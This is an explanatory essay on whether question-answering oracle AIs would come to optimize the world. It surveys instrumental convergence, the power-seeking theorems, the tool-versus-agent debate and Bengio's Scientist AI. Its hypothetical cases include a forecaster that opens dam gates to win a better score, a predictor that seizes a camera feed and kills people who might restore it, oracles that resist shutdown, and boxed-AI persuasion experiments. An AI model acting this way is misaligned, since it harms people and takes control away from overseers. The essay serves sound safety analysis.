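# Does accurate question answering require an oracle AI to optimize the world?

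## What an oracle is, and three meanings of optimization

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions, including forecasts. It doesn't control robots, spend money or carry out other tasks. The standard definition, from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The exception matters because giving an answer is also a way of acting on the world. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI and still be dangerous.

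Oracles are appealing because a very capable system that acts on its own would pursue its goals effectively, whatever they were, and nobody knows how to make sure those goals are good. A system that only answers questions seems to need no goals. A tide table, for example, can be accurate without having any aim for the sea. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, adds that libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want different values in an autonomous AI, but could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. That is far easier to specify than a full set of human values.

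The same paper acknowledges that an oracle that cannot act physically can still persuade people. In role-playing experiments, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and talked the human gatekeeper into letting him out in three of five attempts, although the gatekeeper stood to win ten dollars by refusing. The paper argues that a more intelligent system should manage this more easily "if it wanted to". The danger therefore depends largely on whether a system built to answer questions would come to want anything beyond the answer.

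Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think an oracle can answer questions accurately without optimizing the world. They describe a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements about the world. They say earlier work tried to contain a superintelligence once it existed, whereas they want to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. Their argument depends on the difference between predicting what agents will do and being an agent that chooses its predictions to influence events. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a system good enough at finding answers would already be choosing among actions.

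### One question, three systems

Both camps talk about optimization, a word that has at least three meanings here. The question "Will this river flood on Friday?" helps to distinguish them.

A formula that turns rainfall and river level into a probability can answer it. Hydrologists collect thirty years of records, and a computer adjusts the formula's few weights until it matches those records as closely as possible. On Monday someone enters the week's readings, and the formula multiplies, adds and returns 60%.

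A simulator can answer the question too. It generates ten thousand possible weeks from today's weather maps, throws out those that conflict with the latest gauge readings, and runs the remaining thousand through a model of the valley. The river overflows in 600 of them, so the simulator also returns 60%.

Now suppose the same simulator is part of a larger system that can open the gates of a dam upstream, and that the system chooses whatever will give its forecast the best expected score. Forecasts are graded by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. Lower scores are better. If the system leaves the gates alone, a flood is 60% likely, and a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If opening the gates makes a flood 99% likely, a forecast of 99% has an expected score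 of about 0.01, so the system opens them.

All three may be accurate, and the dam controller might well have the best record over a year of Fridays. It is the only one of the three that acts on the river, but someone who saw only the forecasts and the results could take it for an excellent meteorologist.

The formula involves optimization only in training, when a procedure searched for the weights that best fit the records. That search finished before Monday, and the formula does no searching now. The simulator adds internal search, which means it generates and compares candidate answers, lines of reasoning or future steps before it gives an output. The dam controller adds world-directed optimization, which means it chooses its outputs or actions because of the states of the world it predicts they will cause.

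Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, distinguished internal search from world-directed optimization. A program that solves linear programming problems (finding the best value of some quantity under a set of constraints) runs an optimization algorithm, but if it were connected to an environment, there would be no reason to expect its output to push that environment in any particular direction. Conversely, a simple learning agent that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation will end up steering its surroundings with no search algorithm inside it. For example, a dam controller built on such a table could flood the valley without simulating any rainfall.

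Skalse criticized a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines software with search methods so sophisticated that it plans its own search, then finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt. Skalse argued that Bostrom did not explain this step, because a system can run a very powerful search without selecting its output for its effects on the world. Some readers objected that computers are physical, so every solver rearranges matter and therefore optimizes its environment. Skalse replied by comparing a computer that solves huge linear programs with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from switching it off. These are different machines, and the first might even be the better solver. The distinction seems right, since a simulator heats the room it runs in but does not choose its forecasts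 to produce that heat.

Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Skalse on learned optimizers (trained models that themselves run a search guided by an objective), raised a more difficult objection. He agreed that a search program left to itself will not generally turn into an agent, but argued that a training procedure can turn it into one from outside, so that a model that only searches early in training steers the world later on.

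Some cases are harder to classify. One reader imagined encoding the world's dynamics as a logic problem and asking a powerful solver which actions would reach a goal. That seemed like steering until another reader asked about a solver that finds the plan but does not carry it out. In the river example, someone might ask which gate settings would keep Friday's water below two metres. The simulator can try settings and report the best. It compares actions by their effects, but the person asking chose the aim, and nothing in the program favours that person following the advice.

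A simulator and a dam controller might both print "99%", but a test proposed in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) can tell them apart. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there is an agent, because it would learn to go left if someone moved the cheese. The dam controller is also an agent. If engineers rewired the dam so that the command "open" shut the gates, and the controller found out, it would send the opposite command. The formula and a simulator that models only weather and water are not agents, because they would give the same number as before if the town changed what it does with the forecasts.

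A thermostat fails the test on its own, because it would carry on as before if someone turned the heater into a cooler. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error, once training has stopped and the system can no longer adapt. Since goal-directedness often comes partly from the training process, one has to ask what an oracle's training rewarded as well as inspect the finished system.

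### Where instrumental convergence applies

The fear that an oracle would gather resources draws on instrumental convergence, the more general thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and self-preservation. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, presents an early version. It describes "drives" toward protecting oneself and acquiring resources, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's later *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) shows the logical form of the argument. If your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing no chess, then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off. The arguments for the other drives have the same form.

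Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis for agents with final goals and attached conditions to each part of it. An agent has reason to survive if its goal "extends some way into the future". An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and one that can't easily acquire resources may not find them worth the effort. But a harmless-sounding goal does not make an agent safe. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself.

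An agent whose final goal was to give correct answers would be in much the same position. The thesis applies only to agents that choose actions for their effects. It covers the dam controller but not the formula or a pocket calculator, even though the calculator also produces digits of pi. The thesis does not settle whether a very good simulator would become such an agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, and calls it a matter of debate whether a sufficiently capable AI system must be an agent at all.

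Even an agent will not necessarily pursue everything that would help it reach its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines, that certain things would help an agent reach its goals and that the agent is likely to pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank to get it, because other things matter to Thorstad too. This argument is weaker for an agent that cares about only one thing, as an oracle with accuracy as its sole final goal would.

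There is a little evidence on how such tendencies change when training rewards correct answers. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 test scenarios to successive versions of a seven-billion-parameter language model during training that rewarded checkably correct work in areas such as mathematics and coding. A second model judged whether each response contained worrying reasoning, such as reasoning about evading shutdown or copying itself. The rate rose from 25.0% after an earlier phase of training to 46.1% about 200 steps into the phase that rewarded correct answers, then fell to 11.8% by the end. Rewarding correctness therefore did not push this model steadily in one direction, though two judge models agreed on only about 69% of the labels, and the presence of such reasoning in a response does not establish that the model has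 the goal.

### Offline and outcome-based training

Offline training means fitting a model to a fixed dataset that its own outputs cannot change. The flood formula was fitted this way. If an early version of the formula gives a 10% chance to a flood that happened in June 1998, the training procedure adjusts the weights but cannot change what happened. Developers also start training language models this way, by having them predict the next piece of text in existing documents.

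Outcome-based training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did before a good result, where the result may come from the world or from a judge. Chatbot developers use it when they reward the answers that human raters prefer, and Bengio and colleagues object that this selects answers for their effect on the rater. In the river example, a system might issue a forecast every Monday, and the training procedure would wait until Friday and reinforce whatever the system did in weeks when it scored well. If the system can reach the gate controls and happens to open the gates in one of those weeks, the procedure reinforces opening the gates along with good meteorology. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if the system doesn't represent the dam as a dam.

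Researchers also use "outcome-based" in a milder sense. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes models trained on 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, with news articles from before each prediction date. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) likewise hid later information from a language model and graded its probabilities against what had happened, which improved its Brier score by 27%. The reward in such work comes from real events, but a forecast cannot affect events that are already over, so training on settled questions resembles offline training in the respect that matters for an oracle.

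A forecaster that does its own research is closer to acting. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model choose its own web searches, restricted to pages from before each question's cutoff, and rewarded it by Brier score on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. Under this reward, search attempts fell from 3.8 per run to 2.25, while calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) improved by 30–40%. The model was choosing actions, but it chose them to learn about events it could not change.

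When forecasters train on past events, their answers cannot affect the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) removes this safeguard by training them on a live stream of questions about future events. But a forecast about the river on Friday can affect the river only if someone reads it and responds, or if the system has a tool that can control the dam. Where such a path exists, a training procedure that rewards the forecast's score will reward influencing the event as readily as understanding it.

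If we keep training the simulator to answer harder questions than next Friday's weather accurately, it may simply become a better simulator. Or the training may gradually turn it into a system that chooses its answers, its searches and eventually its actions for their effects on the river.

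## The view that answering well gives a system reasons to act on the world

The expectation that a good simulator will turn into something like the dam controller goes back at least to Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). People kept suggesting to Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could simply answer questions, and that it then "wouldn't need any goals at all". His reply has four steps:

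1. Good answers are a narrow target. Almost every way of filling a computer's memory produces no answers, or useless ones.
2. Hitting so narrow a target takes choices about what to learn, what to compute and which of all possible answers to give.
3. A system needs a goal to make those choices well. Without one, nothing favours one line of thought over another.
4. The goal of answering questions gives rise to subgoals, such as acquiring information, finding efficient methods and improving the system's own code.

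It follows that an oracle good enough to be useful is already a powerful optimizer. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful optimizer that doesn't share human values is dangerous even if its only goal is to answer questions.

He suspects that people overlook this because answering feels effortless. When someone asks you the time, you glance at your watch and say "7:30" without noticing that you have a goal. But you wanted to answer, you had bought the watch, and you had learned as an infant to turn your head.

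No one in this debate disputes that good answers are rare among possible outputs, but their rarity shows only that something selected them. With the flood formula, the fitting procedure did the selecting, and it had finished before anyone asked about Friday. Yudkowsky measures optimization by how small a target a process can hit. That measure is the same whether the selection happened during training, in a search inside the system, or out in the world.

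The second step gets more convincing as the questions get harder. Hydrologists can choose the gauges for a flood formula in advance. But when no human knows how to answer a question, an oracle's designers can't specify in advance which papers, measurements and calculations bear on it, so an oracle that outperforms them has to make some of those decisions itself.

The argument's weak point is the word "goal". A simulator might have a rule that it should keep generating possible weeks until its estimate stops moving by more than one percentage point. One could call that rule a goal, but it governs only the simulator's own computation. Before the system would take things from the outside world, it would also have to represent that world as a place where it could obtain better numbers, and prefer the options that obtain them. Yudkowsky expected people to quibble about terminology and insisted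 that the optimization pressure has to exist whatever they call it. The terminology matters here because "acquiring information" covers both reading a file that the operators supplied and breaking into the next county's computers.

A system with goals about the world does have reasons to act on it, as Yudkowsky says. One of his examples is an AI that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easily answered questions. A commenter imagined an oracle that values the number of verified predictions it has made so far. If an army of robots were likely to switch this oracle off and recycle its parts, it would have a strong reason to stop them, because being switched off would stop the count from rising. In both cases, the goal is a total that the system can increase by changing the future.

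Some of the people Yudkowsky argued with proposed forbidding such behaviour by giving the AI an infinite penalty for any effect on the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky replied that thinking is a physical process. Electrons move and disks spin, so the AI incurs the infinite penalty whatever it does, and the penalty no longer favours one option over another. He concluded that telling a system which effects count is a hard problem in its own right, not that an oracle is impossible.

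### Subtasks or subgoals

A later commenter rejected both the third and fourth steps. A toaster toasts because it can't do anything else, not because someone built a general problem solver and gave it the goal of toasting. The commenter thought the same was true of Google's search engine, which is complicated but was never a restrained general problem solver. Software like this has subtasks instead of subgoals, and it does nothing until someone asks it to.

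Blocking a system's usual method can show whether it is carrying out a subtask or pursuing a subgoal. Suppose the flood program loses its connection to the upstream gauge. If reading the gauge is a subtask, the program prints an error or switches to a backup gauge that a programmer listed. But if the system has the subgoal of finding out the river's level, it looks for another way to do so, even one that no programmer listed. It might buy a satellite image, telephone a farmer or guess the password to another town's network.

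By this test the commenter is right about ordinary software, the formula and the simulator, but the reply is weaker for an oracle that has to find its own methods. As the list of fallbacks grows, the oracle's designers have more reason to replace the list with a general ability to get around obstacles. A system that applies this ability to the outside world has the kind of subgoals that worried Yudkowsky.

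Another commenter, Shane, described a design without any such ability. The machine takes in data, computes one enormous probability distribution from it and halts. People then consult the distribution, for example by looking up the chance of one event given another. Shane compared it to the file-compression program GZIP running on an absurdly large computer, since compressing data well and predicting it well depend on finding the same patterns. The commenter Vladimir replied that forming accurate beliefs is a narrow target like any other, so a system pursuing it would have the usual subgoal of acquiring resources. Shane asked why a program that runs and then stops would have that subgoal.

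Vladimir conceded that the argument wasn't conclusive, but guessed that the trouble might start when a system models its own hardware and the outside world as parts of a single computation. Building more hardware would then be another way to continue the calculation. If that is right, the danger comes from a particular kind of self-knowledge and a readiness to use it, and a system could answer questions about rivers very accurately without either.

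Yudkowsky also warned that a machine searching through arbitrary programs for one that predicts well may find one that does so because it contains a self-improving AI. Shane said the design would use a fixed statistical method and would not search so widely. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine could infer Newton's laws, because if it couldn't, it fell well short of an oracle. Shane thought it could at least approximate the laws' effect on its forecasts, but accepted that it might not be what Yudkowsky meant by an oracle. By then they disagreed mainly about how capable a passive machine could be.

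Language models are first trained offline, and they can state and apply Newton's laws, so passive training can teach a system more than Yudkowsky's question suggested. But the training is itself a search through an immense space of possible programs, the kind of search he was worried about.

### The predictor and the camera

Lauro Langosco's "Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist" (2022) gives a concrete example of the argument. By a consequentialist, Langosco means a system that pursues its objective across a large space of possible actions and doesn't ignore any that would help. In the example, a model has to predict what a camera will show next, and its developers score it on accuracy. Streets and faces are hard to predict, so the model would get the highest possible score by taking over the camera's feed and making it blank forever. It would also gain from preventing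 anyone from restoring the feed, including, in Langosco's account, by killing everyone who might.

The camera case shows which behavior would score highest, but a trained model might not behave that way. Langosco considers several fixes. One is to grade the model on what the camera would have shown if the model had stayed silent, but the model might still affect the world in other ways, such as by tampering with the computer it runs on. Another is to train the model offline and never act on its outputs during training, so that seizing the camera never raises the model's score.

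Langosco's answer to this last repair doesn't depend on any reward for seizing things. A capable predictor already makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to run first, and whether to pursue a train of thought or stop and answer. Training has shaped all of these decisions to serve accuracy. If the system became able to break into the hardware it runs on and get more computing power, Langosco argues, the natural generalization would be to use that ability to serve accuracy too. Langosco grants that this isn't logically necessary, but calls it the default assumption for anyone who doesn't know better.

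Two descriptions fit the trained predictor equally well. It may carry out procedures that have tended to reduce error, or it may do whatever it expects will reduce error. The two descriptions imply the same behaviour on the training data and differ only when a new means of reducing error appears. Langosco expects the second to be right. The simulator from the river example fits the first. It discards possible weeks that conflict with the gauge, which serves accuracy, but it has never compared discarding weeks with anything else it might do. One critic replied to Langosco that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, would gradually remove any clumsy early attempt at control before it became skilful.

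### What information and control are worth

We can roughly estimate how much a predictor would gain by acting, starting from a theorem about evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) credits I. J. Good with proving, in 1967, that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson anticipated it in 1931. The theorem holds because someone who has looked at the evidence can still make the choice they would have made without it. On average, then, looking can't leave them worse off, and it leaves them better off if it might improve their choice.

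A forecaster chooses which number to state. Suppose that a flood on Friday has a 50% chance of happening, and that the forecaster's penalty is its Brier score. If it states 50%, the penalty is 0.5², or 0.25, whether or not the flood happens. No other number has a lower expected penalty. Stating 70%, for instance, has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7², which is 0.29.

Now let the forecaster check a gauge that gives the right signal 80% of the time, whether or not a flood is coming. If the gauge signals a flood, the chance of one rises to 80%, and the forecaster says so. The expected cost is then

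0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

The calculation is the same if the gauge signals no flood, so checking it cuts the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16. The reduction of 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the distance the forecast moved after the gauge was checked. In general, information reduces expected squared error by the average squared distance it moves the forecast. This reduction can be zero but never negative, which is Good's result applied to the forecaster.

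A second gauge of the same quality, with independent errors, reduces the loss by 0.042 to about 0.118. That is less than half the reduction from the first gauge. Further gauges keep helping, but less uncertainty remains to be removed each time.

Opening the dam gates would remove all of it at once. If the forecaster can make the flood certain and then state 100%, the cost is 0. This step is no part of Good's theorem, which concerns observations that leave the event alone. It teaches the forecaster nothing about the weather, but it earns the better score. (If people react to forecasts, the forecast itself can serve as the lever.)

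Good's theorem has exceptions. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false", and *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that it fails for agents with imprecise beliefs. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and gives up 90 of them to avoid learning how others have predicted its next choice. Learning the prediction would change its choice, and the others, foreseeing this, would have withheld a gift of 100 paperclips. A forecaster reading a river gauge is not in such a position, so for it control is still better than information, and information is still better than answering at once.

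This ranking affects what a system does only under further conditions, one of which is that the actions are available to it. A program that can only print a number that nobody reacts to doesn't have the option with a loss of 0.

Either the system must also select actions by their expected score, by comparing options before it acts, or outcome-based training must do so. Neither happens with the simulator, so the 0 at the top of the ranking doesn't influence it.

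Finally, the benefit of acting must outweigh its drawbacks. Suppose the operators have probability c of catching a system that tampers with the gates, and give it the worst possible penalty, 1, if they do. Its expected penalty for tampering is c, so once c exceeds 16%, it does better to read the gauge. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or develop new technology first, since that would delay the milk. Gathering information can also be a bad choice, and reading the gauge isn't worthwhile if it lowers the system's score by more than 0.09. The forecaster that Afifi and colleagues trained to do its own web searches ended up searching less often, although its reward was accuracy.

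Some people argue that these costs would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is making an assumption about what the agent wants. That is a fair answer when the agent's desires are unknown, but it helps less with an oracle whose only aim is a low Brier penalty. The flooded town is not a cost to such a system. The risk of failing or getting caught could deter it, but that risk probably shrinks as the system becomes more capable.

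### The power-seeking theorems

The river calculation covers only one goal and one dam. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that most goals would lead an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent making choices over time. The world has a finite number of states. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, perhaps with some randomness, and it receives a reward that depends on its state. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the next reward counts, and close to 1 rewards in the distant future count almost as much as present ones. They assume that the agent behaves optimally, meaning that no other way of choosing actions would get it more reward at that discount rate.

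In one example, the agent stands at a fork with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The left exit leads to a small room with one place where the agent can stay put, and the right exit leads to a room with two. If the agent maximizes its average reward over endless time, only the place where it ends up matters. Some assignments of reward make shutdown the best place to end up. In any of these, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a resting place in the right-hand room makes going right optimal. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours survival, so survival is optimal for at least half of the ways of distributing the same rewards among the states.

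*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the bound in this example to three quarters, because three of the four places where the agent can stay put are outside shutdown. The imbalance should be greater in a richer world, and the paper suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in shutdown receives 1/2 on average. An agent that can move freely between two states goes to the better one, whose reward averages 2/3, and stays there. In this sense, an agent with more options has more power. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would also accumulate resources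 at the expense of others.

A myopic oracle, which tries only to maximize its score on the current question, doesn't fit these assumptions well. Turner and colleagues note that left and right are equally likely to be the better choice when the discount rate is 0 and rewards are drawn in the same way for every state. A myopic oracle is close to that case. The shutdown result depends on an endless future that a dead agent misses out on, but a myopic oracle that has already received its score loses nothing when someone switches it off. The oracle that counts its verified predictions is different, because shutdown would prevent it from adding to its count.

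Some cases fall in between, such as an oracle that spends a month on one question, running thousands of searches and calculations before it answers. It receives only one score, but a shutdown in the second week would ruin that score, so it has a reason to stay on until it has finished.

Another mismatch is that the agent in the theorems always knows which state it is in, and its optimal behaviour is calculated with the workings of the world already known. Outcomes may still be random, but the agent has nothing to find out. The model therefore has no role for gathering information, the subgoal that matters most to a predictor. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of its situation and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

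Gallow asked what follows if an agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. But in a series of decisions, Gallow finds that the agent is more likely to make choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose a different prize is offered each day for many days, and the game ends when the agent takes one. An agent with random desires will probably wait on the first day, because the prize it most wants is probably offered later.

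But a preference for more choices can favour risking death. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so the preference favours it. Gallow also finds that randomly chosen desires tend to favour keeping one's desires unchanged, at least in many simple decisions, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires this. Gallow finds no general tendency to favour gathering resources or self-improvement.

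Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that even a sound proof about keeping options open falls far short of proving that AI systems would disempower humanity. Thorstad also questions the method of counting reward functions by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent might recognise that these states are much alike and disregard their number, but then it should also disregard the number of states outside shutdown. Alternatively, most agents might really go to Dreamland, in which case engineers have an easy way to make them harmless.

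Thorstad's other main objection is that the theorems don't account for what designers intend. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Under most ways of shuffling moral value among these four acts, the best act is something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a person with ordinary morals to attack her. Designers don't assign an oracle's rewards at random either. If the states include both the forecast and the outcome, shuffling the rewards produces goals such as forecasting a flood in a dry week. The best actions under most of those goals are little evidence of what an oracle would do if its designers reward accuracy.

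Under this objection, the theorems no longer support the fear that an accurate oracle would seek power, but that doesn't show that the oracle is safe. Its goal is known, so the river calculation applies directly, without any reasoning about randomly chosen goals. Gallow found that agents with random desires lean slightly towards acts that leave less to chance. For an agent that wants the lowest Brier penalty on Friday's forecast, leaving less to chance on Friday is the whole aim. A myopic oracle has no reason to hoard computers for next year's questions, but if it can reach the gates and chooses its actions by their expected score, it will still open them this week.

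## The view that prediction differs in kind from control

People who think an oracle can be both accurate and harmless argue that it gives the answer the evidence best supports, regardless of what readers will do with that answer. An agent, by contrast, chooses its outputs for their results.

Suppose the town beside the river evacuates whenever the forecast chance of a flood on Friday is above 50%, and that evacuating has no effect on the water. The simulator outputs 60%, so people leave. The next year the council raises the threshold to 70%. In the same weather the simulator outputs 60% again, and people stay. A system optimizing for an empty town would have output 71%, because 60% no longer triggered an evacuation.

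*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and a partly different team, proposed an oracle of this kind called Scientist AI. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that anyone who acts on such a system's advice has turned it into an agent. A defender of the design replied that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, "even if you try to prevent those outcomes". The defender argued that an oracle's answers depend on something like truth, so what happens varies with how people respond to them. This reply assumed that the builders had succeeded in making such an oracle, and it set aside self-fulfilling forecasts.

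In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues compare their ideal AI to a law of physics, such as gravity, which pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is under the tree. They count a system as an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, goals and affordances (ways of acting on the world). They want a system with a great deal of intelligence and as few goals and affordances as possible.

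They define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. By their account, an ordinary classifier has no such preference if its training rewards it for the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, but it does have one if the designers count one class double. In the river example, the best forecast under the plain score is the true probability, 60%. If flood weeks count twice, the best forecast is 1.2/1.6, or 75%. The forecaster now exaggerates the chance of a flood, which is a fault in an oracle. But it still has no preference about whether the river rises, and only such a preference would give it a reason to interfere with the dam.

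### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward an early version of this view. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea of "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion between him and Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky developed the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

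Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action.

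He thought that writers on oracles had missed this possibility because they pictured an agent locked in a box to keep it from doing what it wanted. A tool in his sense has no wants, so nobody has to restrain it. He also considered the objection that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself an action. He answered that the tool takes its data as given and, if more would help, prints a recommendation with its reasons. For example, a flood forecaster would report that a second gauge should cut its expected error by 0.042, and the town would decide whether to buy one.

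Karnofsky had read *Dreams of Friendliness* and found its argument about narrow targets vague. He pointed out that existing software hits such targets all the time, and that nearly all of it can run as a tool.

*Tools versus agents* illustrates the proposal with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases and makes everyone young and immortal. A tool would show both plans to a person, who could reject the first.

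Yudkowsky replied the same year. He thought the proposal sounded safe largely because Karnofsky had stated it in English. "Summarize the plan for the user" describes a result, but somebody still has to write a program that achieves it.

For the calculation in step one, Google Maps can use standard search methods on a map whose roads are already known. Harder problems have no standard method. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An oracle that did better than people at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code, even if it were called a tool.

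Explaining the plan is difficult too. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. An oracle might print a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, and no human could check how the protein folds. If the designers then required plans that the user understands, the program would have to model the user, predict what the user would believe after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. It would then be choosing its outputs for their effects on a person.

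In one reader's example of how this could go wrong, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide in despair. The reply is correct and the treatment costs nothing. Another reader answered that a tool would normally find the answer in one part of the program and display it in another, without scoring the display by what it leads people to do. Route planners work this way. This separation is a good defence as long as people can judge the answer without an explanation tailored to them.

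Yudkowsky didn't deny that a tool might be safer than an agent, but he wanted people to compare the two mathematically. He also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice. A car adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver, and a trading program places its orders in microseconds, because the delay of waiting for a human would outweigh the benefit.

Karnofsky was right that a program can work out a plan without executing it, but his tool is still a planner that chooses actions by their expected results. Its safety depends on the people who read the plan. A stronger version of the view needs a system that doesn't rank actions.

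### A predictor with one right answer

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe takes a context and a statement, and returns the probability that the statement is true in that context. It keeps no memory between questions. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what someone would believe if they started from a given set of assumptions and correctly took all the data into account.

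The starting assumptions form a prior, which assigns a probability to every causal model of the world that a computer program could express, with higher probabilities for simpler models. Each model's probability then rises or falls according to how well the model explains the data. The answer to a question is the average of the models' answers, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose there are only two models of the river, equally probable at the start. One gives a 10% chance of a flood in weeks like this one, and the other gives 70%. The records contain one such week, and the river flooded. The second model made that flood seven times as likely as the first did, so its weight rises to 7/8 and the other falls to 1/8. The forecast for Friday is therefore

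7/8 × 70% + 1/8 × 10% = 62.5%.

The prior, the models and the data determine this number. It does not depend on what the forecaster or anyone else wants the river to do. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest, meaning that it is calibrated and not strategic. It can still be wrong if the data are sparse or the prior is bad.

The training loss measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior. It is zero only if every answer matches, so a perfectly trained Predictor can't choose one answer over another. In the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic doubted that this removes all choice. Several world models might fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and a superintelligent system could choose among them unnoticed. The exact posterior rules that out because it averages over the models. But no computer can calculate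 the exact posterior over every possible causal model, and an approximation might favor the 10% model or the 70% model with little increase in loss.

Much of the design concerns the training data. People write text to persuade, entertain or get something done, so a model that learns to continue text also learns how people pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues want to convert every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when.

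In the river example, a gauge reading of 3.2 metres is a factual observation. The mayor's remark that the river is safe becomes "On 3 May the mayor told the local newspaper that the river was safe". That record is true even if the river was about to burst its banks. The Predictor has to consider the river's actual safety as one possible explanation of the remark, alongside others such as an approaching election.

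The Predictor treats expressions of goals the same way. If a story contains the line "I won't let them switch me off", an ordinary language model learns to produce such lines in similar settings, while the Predictor learns that somebody wrote the line and has to explain why. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. Ordinary training would push a model towards repeating the claim, but training on records that attribute the claim to its sources would mainly teach the model about the people making it.

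Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion has to achieve but give no algorithm for it, and somebody has to decide which measurements and proofs count as verified. In politics or history, nearly every record will be a report of what someone said, so the Predictor would have to rely on what it learned about true statements in fields with many direct observations. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one fact can explain many reports, but they present it as an assumption to test.

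### Training without regard to consequences

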